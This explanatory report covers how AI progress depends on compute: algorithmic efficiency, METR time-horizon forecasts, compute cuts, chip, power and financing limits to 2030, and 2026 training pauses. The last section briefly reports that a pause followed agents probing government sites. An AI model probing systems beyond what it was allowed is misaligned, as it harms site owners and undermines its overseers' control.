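Developers test new ideas by training models, so experiments need compute. OpenAI uses 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments, which suggests that they are valuable, but this share does not show how much progress would slow with fewer of them.

Some algorithms also help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continued, a developer who increased training compute fivefold a year would see efficiency relative to the LSTM almost double each year, even without new algorithms. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the annual gain would be under 50 per cent.

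*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the total gain from better algorithms to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Most of the other innovations tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale. Together these came to less than a factor of 10, compared with a total of over 20,000 at the scale of recent large runs. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the total comes from extrapolating the results to 10²³. The study also leaves out better data and post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a trained model to reason and follow instructions.

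Recent progress is evidence against the view that AI capability depends entirely on compute growth. Since 2024 the capability index has risen more than twice as fast as it did for models without reasoning training, although growth in chip sales has fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data explain this more easily than scale does. Some of the faster progress could be temporary, since developers had only just begun to exploit reasoning training.

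Partial dependence fits these findings better than either extreme. The middle column of the table is therefore a reasonable starting point, though nobody has measured the share directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues apply the assumption of full dependence to METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR found that the horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues write the horizon h as

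h = F(S·Q)

Q is training compute, S is algorithmic efficiency and F is an unknown function. Algorithms improve as in the models of self-improving AI, but experimental compute is the only research input. If it grows at a steady rate, S settles at λ/β times that rate, where λ/β is again the return to research. Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. When training and experimental compute grow together,

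growth rate of h = γ·(1 + λ/β)·(growth rate of compute)

The horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if γ is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. (For compute that grows fivefold a year, half the growth rate means a factor of 2.2.)

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single value of γ explained 91 per cent of the variation in horizons across 30 data points, and 95 per cent after they corrected for differences in the balance between data and model size. They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They do not consider this evidence decisive,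 because it covers only two families and the gains level off slightly in the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as reported by the press in September 2025, and assumes that compute per dollar improves at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
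|---|---|
| One week at 50% success | 2 years |
| One week at 50% success, if γ falls with scale | 7 years |
| One month at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month at 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after it. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months in 2028. A milestone two doublings away at that point would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings away would arrive 42 months late.

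The model leaves out research labour, both human and AI. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, whose number they assume grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of two- to threefold a year, which would bring the figure closer to 40 per cent. AI systems that do research could make a much bigger difference, but the model treats compute as the only bottleneck and so rules out AI speeding up its own software progress on existing chips.

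*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon metric, predicts that limits on compute will slow the horizon's growth only "somewhat", and that developers will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also expects automated AI research to shorten the later stages of progress towards a one-month horizon.

Newer measurements have made the dates in the forecast out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80 per cent success. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, the horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate. If that relation still held, a doubling every 4.2 months would require compute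 to grow about sevenfold a year, whereas OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold. Either other causes, such as better data, reasoning training and more computation per task, must have contributed, or the relation has changed.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take between three and four more doublings. Even if each doubling takes seven months, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success would arrive in early 2028. Most of the forecast four-year delay would then disappear, because models would reach one month before compute growth slows much. Confirming that they have done so will require new tests, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The forecast still illustrates how a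 slowdown could affect longer horizons and higher success rates, which are further away.

### A sudden cut in compute

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares two AI developers. The first keeps its research compute constant from a given date, while the second has its compute cut to a tenth on that date and held there. It estimates that the second developer takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

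The result depends on how one counts effective compute. *GATE* multiplies all past training by today's algorithmic efficiency, as if a new algorithm also improved training that developers had already finished. Under that assumption, a cut in new training slows progress by only about half or less. The essay counts each operation at the efficiency of the day on which it takes place:

dC/dt = T·S

C is effective training compute, T is the number of training operations a year and S is algorithmic efficiency. A developer with a tenth of the compute can apply a new algorithm to only a tenth as much training. In the long run, the slowdown factor N is

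N = (d·10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here d is the factor by which the cut slows research at a given level of algorithmic efficiency, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If d is 4 and β is 1, progress is 6.3 times slower. The slowdown exceeds d because the smaller developer needs better algorithms, which are harder to find, to reach the same capability.

The estimate of how much research depends on experiments is based on a poll of AI researchers rather than on measurement. The model also assumes that training never has to start over, which favours the developer with less compute, so the true slowdown could be greater.

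### Power, chips and money to 2030

*Trends in AI* describes growth in training compute and data-centre size as likely to continue through 2030. The newsletter on leading developers' share of compute gives reason to doubt this. Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute requires almost fourfold annual growth in production. With chip performance per dollar improving by 49 per cent a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, which is nearly a fifth of present world output.

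For now, lenders seem willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged in 2026. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. Chips and data centres together come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion.

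Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75 per cent interest. The unguaranteed part, which is repaid last if Anthropic defaults, pays 8.5 per cent. The companies behind the deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would take about $900 billion at the same cost per gigawatt. It is less clear that lenders would accept guarantees on that scale from suppliers whose profits depend on the boom.

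Chips are currently the tighter limit. Axios's *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that almost $700 billion of capital spending would not buy enough compute to meet demand. By May, the rental price of AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent. Some suppliers can expand quickly. Broadcom, for example, shipped twice as much compute in Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

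Larger increases in compute take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about six months, but that an expansion costing $300 billion needs new factories and takes four to five years. If investors committed that money at the end of 2026, the first chips would arrive in 2030 or 2031.

Power shortages are already delaying some sites, but they do not yet seem to limit total capacity. They would if capacity kept growing at the rate now planned. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and its capacity then keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it would need almost 190 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is more than twice the 86 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh counts as installed or under construction in the United States.

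A marked slowdown before 2030 is therefore likely unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth, but progress need not stop. Even if spending on chips stayed constant, better chips would raise the compute added each year by 49 per cent. In the worked example, reducing the compute factor from 5 to 1.49 slows progress by 45 per cent if algorithmic progress is independent of compute growth, and by 75 per cent if it depends fully on compute growth.

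### When developers leave compute unused

Developers can also slow down by choice. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) for two weeks on models meant for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training exercises. The Associated Press reported a further pause at OpenAI in September, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

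Safety incidents, not a lack of chips, led to these pauses. They seem to have been short, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a mid-November test of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Chips keep arriving during a pause, so a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year has about 5 per cent more after two weeks, which it can use to catch up. A brief pause therefore delays later models by no more than its own length, unless new safety rules also slow subsequent work.
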